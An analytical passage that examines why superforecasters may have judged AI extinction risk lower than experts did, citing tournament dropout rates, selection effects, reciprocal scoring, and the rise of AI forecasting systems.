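Superforecasters earned the title by making accurate predictions, mostly on political and economic questions with answers due within about two years. This record makes them look like neutral judges, but assuming that little will change is usually a good strategy on such questions, and few contests reward anyone for predicting something unprecedented.

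Joining a long tournament is also a more unusual choice for an AI researcher than for someone whose hobby is forecasting. When the institute announced the tournament's results in 2023, one reader noted that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which might make them readier to accept arguments for expecting catastrophe. This is a guess, since the participants weren't given a personality test. The workload may also have affected who stayed. One participant said the tournament felt like a drag at times, and another participated less than intended because it took so much effort.

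Skilled forecasters aren't always less worried about AI. Another reader observed that several of the best performers in a separate contest, including the forecasting group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that this was a tiny sample picked by someone who shared their worries. If the most worried superforecasters left for safety work, those who remained may also have been, as a group, less worried.

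Reciprocal scoring has a similar weakness. In 2022, people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk, but their scores may be weak evidence of good judgment. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters owed their higher scores to predicting each other. They are a fairly small social group who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may have scored well because they knew each other.

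AI systems may soon provide forecasts from outside these groups. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers do not yet know how far this skill carries over to unusual ones. An AI system has no career to protect, but it learned from text written by people who have one, and a frontier lab may have trained it. Its forecasts of human extinction would also be as hard to check as anyone else's.
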